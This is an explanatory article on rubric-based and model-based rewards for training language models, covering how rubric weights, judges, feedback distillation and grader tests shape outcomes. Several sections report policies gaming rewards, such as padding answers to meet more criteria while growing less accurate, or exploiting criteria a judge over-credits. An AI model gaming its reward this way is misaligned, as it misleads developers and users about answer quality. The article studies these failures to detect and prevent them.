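Even when every criterion is marked correctly, different faults can produce the same reward. For example, an important criterion and an optional one together weigh as much as an essential one, so an answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 0.81, and so does one that recommends the safe dose but leaves out the steps and the remark about severe acidosis. The seven marks can form 128 patterns, but the formula gives only 34 different rewards.

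### Where the gains came from

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Their best method raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. These are relative gains over training in which the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

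Those figures came from the best method, not the weighted sum. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, so it decided how much each criterion mattered. Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights easier to inspect but potentially brittle. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which favours a model trained on them, so the smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more independent evidence.

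They also compared what the judge had in front of it during training. These are the trained models' scores on 1,000 HealthBench prompts kept out of training:

| What the judge used | Score |
|---|---|
| The prompt and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

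A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, a rubric alone added 8.1, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12.0. Much of the benefit therefore comes from telling the judge what a good answer to the particular prompt contains, which a reference answer also does. A generic rubric used for every prompt, with criteria such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

The weights seem to matter little. In another comparison, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. The researchers suspect that models write them poorly because predicting how an answer will go wrong takes experience.

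Rubrics can also help where a verifier already exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that one team got better results from combining answer checks with rubrics than from using either alone. It also reports that another team used rubrics to penalise false reasoning steps in mathematics. Such a rubric could lower the score of the seating solution that multiplies five people by five chairs, even though it arrives at 24.

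### Why a weighted sum can't ask for balance

Suppose three replies to a worried patient get these scores out of 10:

| Reply | Warmth | Accuracy | Equal-weight average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind but wrong | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Right but cold | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Moderate on both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If warmth has a share w of the weight, the three replies score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two always scores at least 5, so the moderate reply never wins, whatever the weight. A judge might still prefer it, because a comforting falsehood and a brutal truth can both fail the patient.

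A weighted sum can favor a one-sided reply over a balanced one because it adds the same amount for each point of warmth, however inaccurate the reply is. Sending the kind reply to half of the patients and the accurate one to the other half would average 5 on each quality, which beats the balanced reply's 4 on each, but no patient would receive a reply that scored 5 on both. A balanced reply that scored 6 on both would win under any weight between 0.4 and 0.6, so a weighted sum can reward balance when the balanced reply is good enough.

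A single number can express the judge's preference if the developer replaces the sum of the two scores with a different rule. Using the lower of the two scores ranks the moderate reply first. So does giving 1 to replies that score at least 3 on both qualities and 0 to the rest.

Both rules have drawbacks. Under the minimum, a reply with 4 for warmth and 10 for accuracy earns no more than the moderate one, so the policy is rewarded only for improving its weakest quality. All-must-pass rules quickly become too strict as criteria are added. If a policy meets each of ten criteria half the time, independently, it meets all ten in one answer out of 1,024. Fewer than 2% of groups of 16 answers would then contain a pass, and the other groups would give GRPO no training signal. Grading errors also accumulate, so a judge that wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer has met will fail an answer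 that meets all ten 40% of the time. The FrontierCode benchmark avoids most of these problems by rejecting an answer outright only if it fails one of a few blocking criteria, and adding up the scores for everything else.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses minimums for a different purpose, to stop judges from giving undeserved credit. In its example, a patient with a new stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether the answer depends on the region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

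In a test of this problem, another model edited 1,000 answers that a judge had credited on some criterion, deleting whatever met that criterion. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit 82.0% of the time and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In a control test that deleted only generic remarks, they kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The judges' marks therefore depended surprisingly little on the content they were supposed to reward.

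MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The lowest score becomes the credit for that criterion, so scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.2 rather than their average of 0.63. The method still adds up the credits across criteria, so it doesn't by itself favour the moderate reply over the two lopsided ones. The full method also revises the rubric during training and tests whether a small model can answer questions from the response. Compared with GRPO with a fixed judge, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points. The gains on HealthBench-Hard were 2.5 to 3.2 points.

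### More complete and worse

A rubric can favour worse answers even when the judge applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical prompts, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The judge agreed on 92% of marks with a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. When the panel compared answers using the rubric, it chose the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric it chose the original model's answer on 78.4%.

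The ratings they gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, suggest why:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that reward it for being correct or leaving something out made up only 8.6%. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. By the end, the policy met 42.5% of the first kind of criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. People can list what a medical answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead or ramble.

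The fall in factual correctness may partly reflect longer answers. The judges' scale counted false claims, with the lowest score for five or more, so a longer answer scores lower even if the same proportion of its claims are false. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers which met more of the criteria contained more false claims, but mostly because they made more claims. The correlation between criteria met and the proportion of claims that were false was close to zero. The extra false claims are still a risk to patients.

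The judges also had instructions to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable, but it favours the original model. The judges were all language models, and the researchers trained each version of the policy only once.

On HealthBench, the same trained model's overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02, and the two judging methods conflicted in this way on 33% of prompts with a clear winner, compared with 70% before. The researchers point out that HealthBench's rubrics give more weight, 22.5%, to avoiding errors and unwanted content. That could explain why judges with a rubric were less generous to the trained model. It doesn't explain why judges without one were less harsh, since the model had never trained on those rubrics, so the conflict probably also depends on the prompts.

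### Criteria that change from one comparison to the next

A rubric written before training can't anticipate every difference between two answers. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a judge model write the criteria after reading both answers. The judge first describes how the answers differ, then chooses criteria and weights for those differences, following a general guide to what matters. It gives each criterion a mark from −2 (the first answer is much worse) to 2 (the first answer is much better).

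Applied to the two condolence drafts, the plain one might get 2 for claiming nothing untrue (weight 5), 1 for practical help (weight 3) and −1 for warmth (weight 2). Its score against the warm draft is

(5 × 2 + 3 × 1 − 2 × 1) ÷ 10 = 1.1

During training, the system compares each answer with one picked at random from its group, rather than comparing every pair, which would take 120 comparisons for a group of 16. It then adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each requirement that a program can check, such as length. The reward is again one number, and the judge may have graded two answers on different criteria, so an answer that scores 1.1 isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.8.

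Jia and colleagues trained the same policy with three kinds of reward:

| Reward | Average of five tests | Grading writing (JudgeMark) | Emotional understanding (EQ-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.4 | 43.8 | 82.2 |
| Rubric, one answer at a time | 69.4 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| Rubric, pairs of answers | 71.3 | 54.4 | 81.2 |

The test of grading accounts for over 70% of the total gain from the first row to the last, and this may be because a policy trained by a judge with explicit criteria learned the judge's way of assessing texts. The score for emotional understanding fell slightly, though one might hope that criteria fitted to each answer would help most there.

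Another comparison tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with this system against a scalar reward model built on the same Qwen model and trained on 26 million comparisons. The model with this system scored 9.8 points higher on RM-Bench, which tests whether graders notice small differences in content despite differences in style, and 16.1 points higher on JudgeBench, which uses difficult reasoning problems. It scored 3.1 points lower on RewardBench 2 and 2.9 points lower on a set of preferences between answers in Chinese. Written principles seem to help more when a careful reader could state why an answer is better, and less when the task is to predict what people will like.

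*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) varies the criteria more crudely, removing a random 30% or 50% of the rubric at each training step but always keeping at least three criteria. If a policy learns to open every answer with a tidy summary because one criterion rewards good organisation, the summary now raises the reward only some of the time. All answers to a prompt lose the same criteria within a step. Otherwise GRPO would compare answers graded on different criteria, and one could score higher because its criteria were easier.

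Randomly removing criteria might discourage tricks by making a lead that rests on one criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 4 because of four criteria worth 1 point each. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of removal, both leads average 2. But the first lead is either 4 or 0, with a standard deviation of 2, while the second has a standard deviation of 1. Training therefore reinforces an answer more consistently when it is better in several ways. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as a proven mechanism.

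They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade its answers to prompts from other datasets:

| Prompts | Criteria removed | Best score | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, dropout raised average scores late in training by up to 3 points on medical prompts and 7 on science. The best scores barely changed, so dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. On science prompts, stopping an ordinary run at its peak, near step 200, would have given a better policy than continuing to step 600 with dropout. Removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers also did worse, perhaps because the policy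 was learning to exploit those criteria. Yang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Graders that write their reasons first

An ordinary reward model computes its score directly from the text. A reasoning reward model first writes an analysis of the answers and then gives a verdict, and its developers usually train it by rewarding verdicts that match known preferences. Writing the analysis lets the model check a calculation or weigh a missing fact against a pleasant tone, but the policy still receives only the verdict.

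The evidence that reasoning makes verdicts better is mixed. Jia and colleagues list the published scores of several such models beside those of scalar ones:

| Grader | Kind | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | Scalar | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| RationaleRM (30B) | Reasoning | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 92.8 | 80.0 |

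Each of the two 70-billion-parameter models did better than the other on some tests. A scalar model a ninth of their size beat both, probably because it learned from far more comparisons. Differences in training data can easily outweigh the effect of reasoning in a table like this. The creative writing experiments were also inconsistent. One reasoning model did best on WritingPreferenceBench, but training a grader to reason lowered its accuracy on LitBench.

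Rewarding a grader for correct verdicts also doesn't ensure that its written reasons are the real ones. It could choose the longer draft because of its length, cite empathy as the reason, and still earn full marks whenever people had preferred that draft too.

Some graders keep more of their judgement by predicting a probability for each possible score. Suppose a judge model is 60% sure that one draft deserves 7 and 40% sure that it deserves 8, while for another draft it is 90% sure of 7 and 10% sure of 8. The most likely score is 7 for both drafts, but the averages are 7.4 and 7.1. The full set of probabilities can also distinguish a draft that every reader would rate 6 from one that half would rate 2 and half would rate 10. Both average 6, so a training program that uses only the average loses that difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues' cautious score, taken from near the bottom of the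 range, would still distinguish them.

### Training on the feedback itself

A written comment can identify a fault that no criterion anticipated. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that such comments are expressive but hard to turn into a score. Several recent methods avoid the conversion by letting the model read the comment.

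*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n, and the model writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." The training program shows the same model the request and the feedback, then computes the probability the model gives each token of its original answer. The model with the feedback acts as the teacher and the model without it as the student. This is called self-distillation because the model learns from its own better-informed predictions.

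Each token gets its own advantage:

advantage = ln(probability with the feedback ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of "+ 1" falls from 0.9 to 0.1 after the model reads the feedback, the advantage of "+ 1" is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.9), or −2.20. The probability of "return" doesn't change, so its advantage is 0. GRPO would have lowered the probability of both. The method also scores tokens the model could have written but didn't, so the feedback can point towards a correction.

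Before training, Qwen3-8B had an accuracy of 27.9% on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. It reached 41.2% with GRPO and 48.8% with self-distillation. The feedback for self-distillation consisted of error messages and failed tests, plus one of the model's own correct solutions where it had found one. After 60 steps, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages and failed tests alone, 42.6% with correct solutions alone, and 48.3% with both.

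The researchers averaged each answer's token advantages into one number to test whether the gain came from the feedback or from scoring tokens separately. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO. A single number per answer can therefore work better than a pass-or-fail score when it is based on richer feedback.

Self-distillation depends on the model being able to use criticism. It did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but its advantage grew with model size. Good feedback on code also did not protect other skills. The model's creative writing score on ArenaHard fell from 13.7 to 11.1, about as much as with GRPO.

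In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) have the model revise its answer after reading a critique, then train it to write the revision from the original prompt alone. They weight each revision by how far its reward exceeds the average for first attempts. If a quarter of first attempts succeed and the revision is right, its weight is 0.75. Comparing revisions only with one another would give each a weight of 0 whenever they all succeeded, so the model would learn nothing from the most useful critiques. A second method trains the model to predict the critique.

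Both methods beat GRPO on reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Simply rewarding the whole conversation improved the revisions but hardly changed the first attempts, which matter most to users who won't supply a critique. But the first method still needs a reward to tell good revisions from bad ones, and for a story that reward comes from another fallible grader.

Better feedback doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that moving a model towards a better-informed teacher can make it worse. An example with three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, shows how:

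| | Excellent (1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.350 |
| Teacher | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.505 |
| Student after a small step | 13.6% | 39.1% | 47.3% | 0.332 |

The teacher is better on average but almost never gives the mediocre answer. The usual objective penalizes the student most for the answer it most overuses relative to the teacher, which here is the mediocre one. Much of the probability it takes from that answer goes to the bad one. The step in the table multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher ÷ student)^0.1, then rescales them to sum to 1. With a fixed teacher, enough of these steps would reach 0.505, but in self-distillation the teacher usually changes along with the student.

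Agrawal and colleagues instead train the student to make the teacher's answers more probable. In the same example, one small step of this kind raises the average reward to about 0.372. They prove that, under standard assumptions, small enough steps always help when the teacher is better on average. Their method also outperformed self-distillation in tests on science, code and mathematics. The guarantee still depends on the teacher being better by the standard that matters, and a critic who dislikes plain condolence messages would produce a teacher that writes effusive ones.

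### How much information does a reward carry?

Song and colleagues describe the usual reward as a single bit of information per answer, and consider it an unreasonably uninformative source for what models learn from it. One bit is in fact the most that a pass-or-fail result can carry. If an answer passes with probability p, the average information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

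A pass-or-fail result carries on average 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, about 0.47 bits at 10% and only 0.08 at 1%, because an expected failure carries almost no information. One pass through the questions in *DeepSeekMath* produces nine million answers. Their pass-or-fail results would come to at most nine million bits, or just over one megabyte, and to less than a tenth of that at a pass rate of 1%.

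Error messages can distinguish failures that all get the same reward. If a program fails 50 times in a row, the rewards are all 0, but the messages may report a division by zero, then a wrong index, then a result that is too large by one. Hübotter and colleagues used such messages to train a model by self-distillation on single problems that the original model solved less than 3% of the time in 64 attempts. Self-distillation found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling needed, whereas GRPO can't start learning on such a problem until the model has solved it.

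A reward can still be a good summary when it carries few bits, because bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not whether it concerns anything the judge cares about. For someone who only needs to know whether the seating answer is 24, pass or fail is the whole judgement, and a page of comments on the layout would add thousands of bits but nothing useful. A reward model's score with many decimal places can also carry more bits than a pass or a fail, but if the last decimals are noise, GRPO may magnify them into a strong push in a random direction.

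The policy has also written several answers already, so the reward only has to indicate which one to imitate, not describe a good answer. Picking one answer out of 16 takes 4 bits, even if the answer is a ten-page proof that would take many thousands of bits to write out.

How well training uses the information in a reward also matters. In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues trained two models on science questions and tool use with pass-or-fail rewards and no other feedback. When one attempt passed, they showed it to the model as a hint for reassessing the failed attempts. Average accuracy reached 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, which used the same kind of reward.

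The condolence message has a different problem, which is that the critic may not know enough about the colleague. If neither the critic nor the model knows that she hadn't spoken to her father for years, the critic may recommend exactly the sentence that will hurt her, however detailed the feedback is and however much the model learns from it.

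## How can a score be tested before training relies on it?

Developers can compare a grader with people's judgements before they train a policy on it. They keep some comparisons out of the grader's training, each with two answers and a record of which one a person preferred. They then count how often the grader gives the preferred answer the higher score. If it does so in 760 of 1,000 comparisons, it agrees with people 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A result on 1,000 comparisons can easily shift by two points by chance, so a grader at 77% isn't clearly better.

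### How much agreement is enough?

If a score agrees with human labels 76% of the time, we can't tell how good that is without knowing how often people agree with each other. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, had several language models decide whether an article supported the claims in its summary. The models matched the human labels 70–74% of the time, and two people matched each other 73% of the time, so the models did about as well as another person would have.

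Human agreement is not a strict ceiling, though. Suppose that for every summary, each person gives the more common answer with probability p. Two people then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 73% when p is 0.84. A model that always gave the more common answer would match a randomly chosen person 84% of the time. But suppose instead that people all agree on 46% of the summaries and toss a coin on the rest. Two people still agree 73% of the time, because 0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5 = 0.73, and now no model can do better than 73%. The true ceiling could be anywhere between these two figures, and a developer needs several labels for each item to find out where.

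### What a benchmark score predicts

Public benchmarks use a similar test on a fixed set of prompts and usually emphasize correctness more than taste. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts that test factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In every group except the last, the reward model must score the one good answer above three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

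The researchers also checked whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be. They had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt and used each of 113 reward models to pick one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen answers, on tests that mostly covered mathematics, code, facts and instructions.

The results of training were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same policy separately against each of 17 reward models. Reward models that shared the policy's origins and had learned from similar prompts all produced about the same result, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on a different starting model often failed to improve the policy, even with top benchmark scores. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe of a successful reward model to their own base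 model.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that higher RewardBench scores didn't necessarily produce better policies. Training against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the reward by making answers longer, while a 72-billion-parameter one kept their length much more stable. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares reward models' rankings on its own benchmark with their rankings by performance in use. The correlation was 0.26 for picking the best of several answers and 0.37 for PPO, and two other benchmarks had lower correlations. All the reported correlations are multiples of 1/35, as they would be for rankings of six models, so even the highest could easily be due to chance.

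In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same policy against two judge models whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved in one and collapsed in the other.

The judges' written reasons suggest an explanation. In one of the paper's examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to a lecture on the biology of anxiety, but gives the reply's bullet points as its reason. A policy trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the judge whose policy collapsed gave unsound reasons for 59.0% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40.0% for the other judge.

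Lai and colleagues therefore count a verdict as correct only if both the choice and the reasons are right. This measure correlated at 0.92–0.96 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.22–0.38 for accuracy alone. Most of that difference comes from the single collapse. For the other six judges, the paper's figures give correlations of 0.81–0.92 with the check on reasons and 0.65–0.81 without it. The check still helps, but six judges are very few, and the researchers had trained four of them.

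The check also relies heavily on Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons and decided whether other models' reasons matched them. Given those roles, it is unsurprising that Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of unsound reasons when tested as a judge. The check may also fail a judge that gives a valid reason different from the reference, and it will pass one that writes a good reason it didn't use.

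### A flaw too rare to lower the accuracy

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 condolence messages, and 20 of them contain an invented memory. The reward model scores those 20 above all the others but ranks the remaining 980 perfectly. The chance that a random pair contains at least one of the 20 is

1 − (980 ÷ 1,000) × (979 ÷ 999) = 0.04

so the reward model is right on at least 96% of random pairs. Yet the highest-scoring message of the 1,000 always contains an invented memory. Even the best of 16 random messages would contain one 28% of the time, and the best of 64 would do so 73% of the time. Training has a similar effect, because it makes the highest-scoring messages more probable.

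Developers can look for such flaws by generating many answers to each prompt and asking people to read only the top-scoring ones. Fein and colleagues similarly had readers compare the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of 64 stories. Checking only the top answers takes far less reading than checking them all, but it can't reveal a flaw that the policy doesn't yet produce.

### Changing one thing at a time

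Matched pairs, in which two messages differ in only one way, can help show why a reward model scores the wrong message higher. An ordinary comparison can't show this because the messages differ in many ways. A developer could take 200 condolence messages and make a second version of each, replacing a plain sentence with an invented memory of the same length. If the reward model scores the second version higher in 140 of the 200 pairs, invented memories tend to raise its scores, and length can't explain the difference.

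Exact matches are hard to make, so benchmarks often use approximate ones. WritingPreferenceBench compares texts that are meant to be equally correct and similar in length. Malik and colleagues produced off-topic answers by slightly rewriting a prompt and having a language model answer the altered version, so the answers were fluent but addressed the wrong question. To test precise instructions, they added a requirement such as avoiding the letter "u" and checked by hand that following it hadn't made the good answer worse in other ways. The reward model with the best overall score picked the on-topic answer 98.4% of the time, but picked the answer that followed the precise instruction only 66.3% of the time.

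*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge model for Indian languages that scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a judge about nine times its size. Training a policy against this judge improved the policy's code and general knowledge. But on tests that ask for a short answer taken from a passage, the policy lost 24–38 points on a measure of overlap with the expected answer. It still included the right words about as often as before, but now put them in a sentence. Matched pairs, with the same answer given once bare and once in a sentence, could have shown before training whether the judge favoured the extra words.

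This method detects only faults that somebody thinks to test for. A reward model may also score a quality differently depending on what else is in the message. For example, it might ignore an invented memory in a short message but reward it in a long one, so a developer needs pairs of both lengths.

For mathematics, a program can generate test cases along with the correct verdict for each, so no person has to judge the results. Xin's audit of four answer checkers applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers. Any rejection of a rewrite that keeps the meaning, such as adding a full stop, is a false negative, and any acceptance of one that changes the meaning, such as adding 1 to a number, is a false positive.

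A test needs both kinds of rewrite, because a checker that accepts everything would pass a test made only of equivalent answers. One of the four checkers accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a verdict, but it was also the one that accepted answers that were off by one for numbers of 10,000 or more. It returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, usually because it couldn't read the notation. Xin counts these failures separately from rejections because they need a different fix. Developers should also test the exact settings they will use in training, since two configurations of one software library disagreed on 49.9% of the answers.

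The audit doesn't show how often a policy writes each form. A checker that rejects answers ending in a line break does no harm if the policy never ends an answer that way. Safe rewrites are also harder to find for prose, where changing "your father" to "your dad" alters the tone. Some changes should still leave the score almost the same, such as calling the colleague Helen instead of Priya in both the request and the draft.

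### Looking for separate qualities inside the model

A reward model's score is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding of the prompt and answer. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, test what the embedding contains. They leave the reward model unchanged and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict one quality of an answer from the embedding. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

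If the probe can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, the reward model's score is unlikely to do so either, because it is also a weighted sum of the same numbers. But a successful probe doesn't prove that the score uses the quality. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for warmth and one for accuracy:

| Draft | Warmth | Accuracy | Score with weights 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
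| Warm, with an invented memory | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Plain and truthful | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A probe could recover accuracy perfectly from the second number even if the score doesn't depend on that number. Probing can therefore show that a reward model lacks information, but not that the model correctly weights the information it has.

The researchers trained ten reward models from two base models, using between 50,000 and 400,000 preference comparisons for each, and then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. For every quality, the probe's accuracy and the policy's win rate had a correlation above 0.8. More data may have raised probe accuracy and win rates separately, so the result doesn't show that researchers can use probing to choose between reward models of different designs.

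High accuracy can also be misleading when most answers have the same label. Five published reward models scored exactly 90.9% on the easier version of the complexity test, probably because about 91% of the test answers had one label and the probe always predicted it.

### Searching for the highest and lowest scores

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched every possible one-token answer to a question, whereas every test so far starts with answers that a person chose or a model wrote. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each of ten reward models score every token in its vocabulary, which held about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens.

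One reward model gave its highest score to the word "LOVE" and ranked the obscure word "sonder" among its top ten. Another, from the same developer, scored "freedom" highest. The second model ranked 19th on the RewardBench leaderboard, yet it gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, placing the word among fragments of computer code. The researchers suggest that names of minority groups appear in training data mostly in rejected or unsafe answers, so the reward model learns to give the names themselves low scores. A benchmark would miss this fault if its prompts rarely mentioned those groups.

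They also compared the reward models with people who had ranked thousands of things, people and ideas on a website called EloEverything. They used Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.29 between reward models and people, or agreement on about 65% of pairs, and 0.55 between two reward models, or about 78%. The website's users are not a representative sample, and they answered a slightly different question, "Which do you rank higher?" That can explain part of the disagreement with people. It can't explain why the reward models disagreed with each other, because they all scored the same prompt.

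Scoring every possible answer is impossible for longer answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens already allows about 16 billion two-token combinations. Christian and colleagues therefore started from an arbitrary string and repeatedly swapped tokens to raise or lower its score. Many of the highest-scoring strings contained emoji and were ungrammatical.

A search like this can find faults that nobody suspected, but not all of them will matter. A policy may never write such strings, especially if training penalizes it for drifting from its original style. The search can also miss faults in ordinary prose, such as a high score for a fluent but invented memory.

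### Checking the size of the scores

Checking that a score ranks outputs in the same order as human ratings does not test whether its values match theirs. *CogEvol* (2026), a technical report on models that generate interactive lesson pages, compares a training reward with human ratings of 128 pages. The rank correlation was 0.749, but the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

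If every score were 0.29 too high, a developer who released every page that scored above 0.5 would be misled, but GRPO wouldn't be affected. Errors that vary between answers would affect GRPO, because they change the gaps between the answers' scores. A developer can look for these errors by sorting outputs into score bands, such as 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, and comparing the average human rating in each band.

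An earlier version of the reward had a more serious problem of scale. Its judge model gave the top mark for scientific correctness to 91% of the pages from one model. Training used groups of eight, and if the marks were independent, all eight pages would get the top mark in 0.91⁸, or 47%, of groups. In those groups, the criterion would not separate the pages. The developers rewrote the judge's instructions to describe what each mark means, which cut the share of top marks to 3% and raised the rank correlation between the judges' marks and human ratings from 0.672 to 0.741.

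The final figure of 0.749 may overstate how well the reward guides training. The 128 pages came from a weak model and a strong one, which each wrote eight pages for each of eight prompts. If a person rated all the strong model's pages above all the weak model's, a reward that gave every strong-model page the same high score and every weak-model page the same low score would reach a rank correlation of about 0.87. That reward would give GRPO no signal, because GRPO compares pages that one policy wrote for one prompt. A better test would calculate the correlation within each set of eight pages that one model wrote for one prompt, then average the results.

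A reward doesn't have to match human ratings everywhere. The CogEvol team assigned a score of zero to 18 pages that failed its automatic checks, typically because they didn't respond to anything the user did. The human rater gave 13 of these pages some credit for their appearance. The team deliberately kept this disagreement so that the policy couldn't earn rewards for attractive pages that don't work.

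### Can a judge model replace the annotators?

Many of these tests use a judge model where people would be too slow or expensive, so the judge must be tested too. A developer can treat the judge as another annotator. With three human annotators, the developer leaves one out, measures how often that person agrees with the other two, and then measures how often the judge agrees with the same two. Repeating this for each person shows whether the judge agrees with the group at least as often as its members do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror, whose work Gehrmann cites, developed a statistical version called the alternative annotator test.

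Suppose the person left out agrees with the others 73% of the time on average, and the judge agrees with them 75% of the time. With enough comparisons, that would support using the judge on similar outputs, but not on a new language or on the unusual text that a policy may produce later. A group of non-experts may also share a mistake, in which case a judge that makes the same mistake will score higher on the test.

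A second judge model is a poor substitute for people in this test. In Gehrmann's experiment with summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other 89% of the time but with the human labels only 70–74% of the time. Gehrmann suggests the two models rely on similar features of the text. Raj and colleagues used a language model to label the preferences in their Indian-language data, and acknowledge that nobody has validated their judge against human preferences in those languages.

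The judge should also be tested under the same conditions as in training. Raj and colleagues' judge writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It scored 88.3 on JudgeBench, but only 83.7 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, because the limit cut off some of its responses before the verdict. A test without that limit would overstate how well the judge performs in a training run that has it.

### When several ratings are defensible

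Testing a grader by its agreement with a single label penalises it for choosing an answer that other competent people would have chosen. RewardBench 2 includes 102 prompts that address part of this problem, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should exceed the gap between the highest and lowest right ones. Scores of 5.0 for "red", 4.2 for "green" and 2.0 for "brown" pass, because red leads green by 0.8 and green leads brown by 2.2.

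Even a reward model that passes its tests can make a policy's answers less varied during training. If a policy answers "red" once and "green" three times, and "red" scores slightly higher, GRPO magnifies that difference and discourages "green" as if it were wrong. A developer can avoid this by treating small differences in score as ties.

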